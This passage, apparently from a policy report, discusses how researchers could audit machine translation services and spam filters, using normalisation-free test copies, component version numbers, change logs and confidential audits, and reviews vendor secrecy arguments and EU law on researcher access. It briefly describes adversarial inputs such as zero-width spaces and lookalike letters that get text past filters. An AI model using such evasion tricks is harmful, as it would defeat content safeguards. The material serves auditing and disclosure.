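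| Change log | What the vendor says it changed, and when | Which weaknesses existed before | Few, if entries are short | Low |
| Test copy with normalisation switched off | How the tokenizer and model treat raw text | Weaknesses that cleaning normally hides | The model's behaviour, but not its weights | A second service to run |
| Confidential audit | Any of the above, and the effect of each repair | Little, unless details leak | Code and weights, to a few people under contract | Staff time for every audit |

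A test copy without normalisation lets the researcher send a text $z$ straight to the tokenizer:

$$y = D(M(T(z)))$$

Suppose the ordinary service translates ba⟨U+200B⟩nk as "ba nk", and the researcher sends the same characters to the test copy. If the test copy outputs "banque", the model can handle the zero-width space, so normalisation must have spoiled the text in the ordinary service. The model can't have learned to treat the character as a space, because it would then have output "ba nk" in both tests. If the test copy also outputs "ba nk", the model can't handle the raw character, but the ordinary service may never have passed that character to the model. The normalised text would show whether it did.

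Version names could help even more if the vendor numbered the components separately instead of giving the whole service one number. If a sentence fails with rules 14 and model 7 but succeeds with rules 15 and model 7, changing the rules is enough to repair it. If it also succeeds with rules 14 and model 8, changing the model is enough too. If the vendor let outsiders combine old and new versions, they could fill in the whole two-by-two repair table this way without seeing any code.

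A change log gives researchers a date to compare with their saved outputs, but it can't replace such tests because it records only what the vendor says it did. If the log lists a new rule for invisible characters in May but the altered sentences started to work in March, the rule can't be the whole explanation.

### The vendors' case for secrecy

Attackers can use the same information as auditors. With a model's weights, they can calculate how each change to an input would affect the output instead of estimating it from many queries. Evtimov and colleagues report that designers of machine-learning systems prefer to keep details hidden for protection. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk and propose giving auditors access under technical, physical and legal safeguards, without publishing the weights.

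The argument is weaker for normalised text. Anyone who can query a translator can already test which characters it removes, so returning the cleaned sentence mainly saves them time. But if a mail filter returned the cleaned text to the sender, spammers would get feedback they now lack. The vendor can avoid this by showing the text only to the customer's administrator and keeping it out of message headers, where Proofpoint's scores leaked.

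Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold weights than to withhold a version number. Mitchell (2024), an AI researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that transparency doesn't require revealing trade secrets to competitors. Many open-source programs already remove invisible characters, so a rule that does this is hardly a secret. A spam filter's complete list of rules could be a trade secret, since it may have taken years of work against particular senders to develop.

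Maintenance is the most convincing objection to keeping old versions available. Each version uses computing power and needs security updates, and a public copy may preserve a known weakness. The vendor could limit these problems by keeping each version for six months and giving access only to researchers who apply. Returning the normalised text is less expensive, but customers may build software that depends on it, which would make the normalisation rules harder to change.

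A confidential audit addresses most of these objections, but readers then have to trust the auditor. With full access to a product, Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often came from the hand-written logic that combined the outputs of several models, so improving any single model wouldn't fix them. Outsiders would have struggled to discover this, but other researchers can't check the finding because the paper doesn't name the product.

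### What European law provides

No European law in force in 2026 gives researchers a general right to inspect a translation service or a spam filter, but three laws cover parts of the problem.

The AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, if the provider's documents aren't enough to assess compliance or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks. This power could cover a large language model that a company also uses for translation, but it is less clear whether it would cover cleaning software that belongs only to the translation product. The Act also gives national authorities access to documents and, under stricter conditions, source code for systems classed as high-risk. Ordinary translation and spam filtering are not in that class. Even in sensitive areas such as asylum, translating initial documents may fall outside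 the high-risk rules, because the Act's introductory text gives it as an example of a preparatory task.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers access only to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get already public data without official approval, but they need a national authority's approval for other data. Either way, they must be studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. A team could apply to study how lookalike letters get hate speech past a social network's filter. A translation website isn't an online platform under the law because it doesn't publish its users' texts, and the law's introductory text also excludes email. If a request that needs approval would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, the platform can ask the authority to change the request, but the platform must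 propose another way to provide the data.

Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software products to tell public authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This rule could cover a mail filter that companies install on their own servers, but generally not a translation website. It is uncertain whether using a few invisible characters to lower a spam score would count as exploiting a vulnerability.

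Researchers also need protection when they test a service without the vendor's permission. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports of AI flaws, broad-scope disclosure programmes that legally protect good-faith research, and a shared system that sends each report to every affected company. With such programmes, Boucher's team would not have had to guess whether its findings were in scope. The shared system would reduce the conflict between bounties and coordinated disclosure.

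The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts part of the legal protection. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. The code is voluntary, and this promise covers only the most capable models, so it doesn't protect someone who tests a spam filter or a specialised translation model.

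Customers can negotiate for more than the law provides. A hospital or court that buys a translation service can require in the contract that the vendor supply normalised text, separate version numbers and notice of changes. It can also ask for the right to share these with a researcher when a translation goes wrong.
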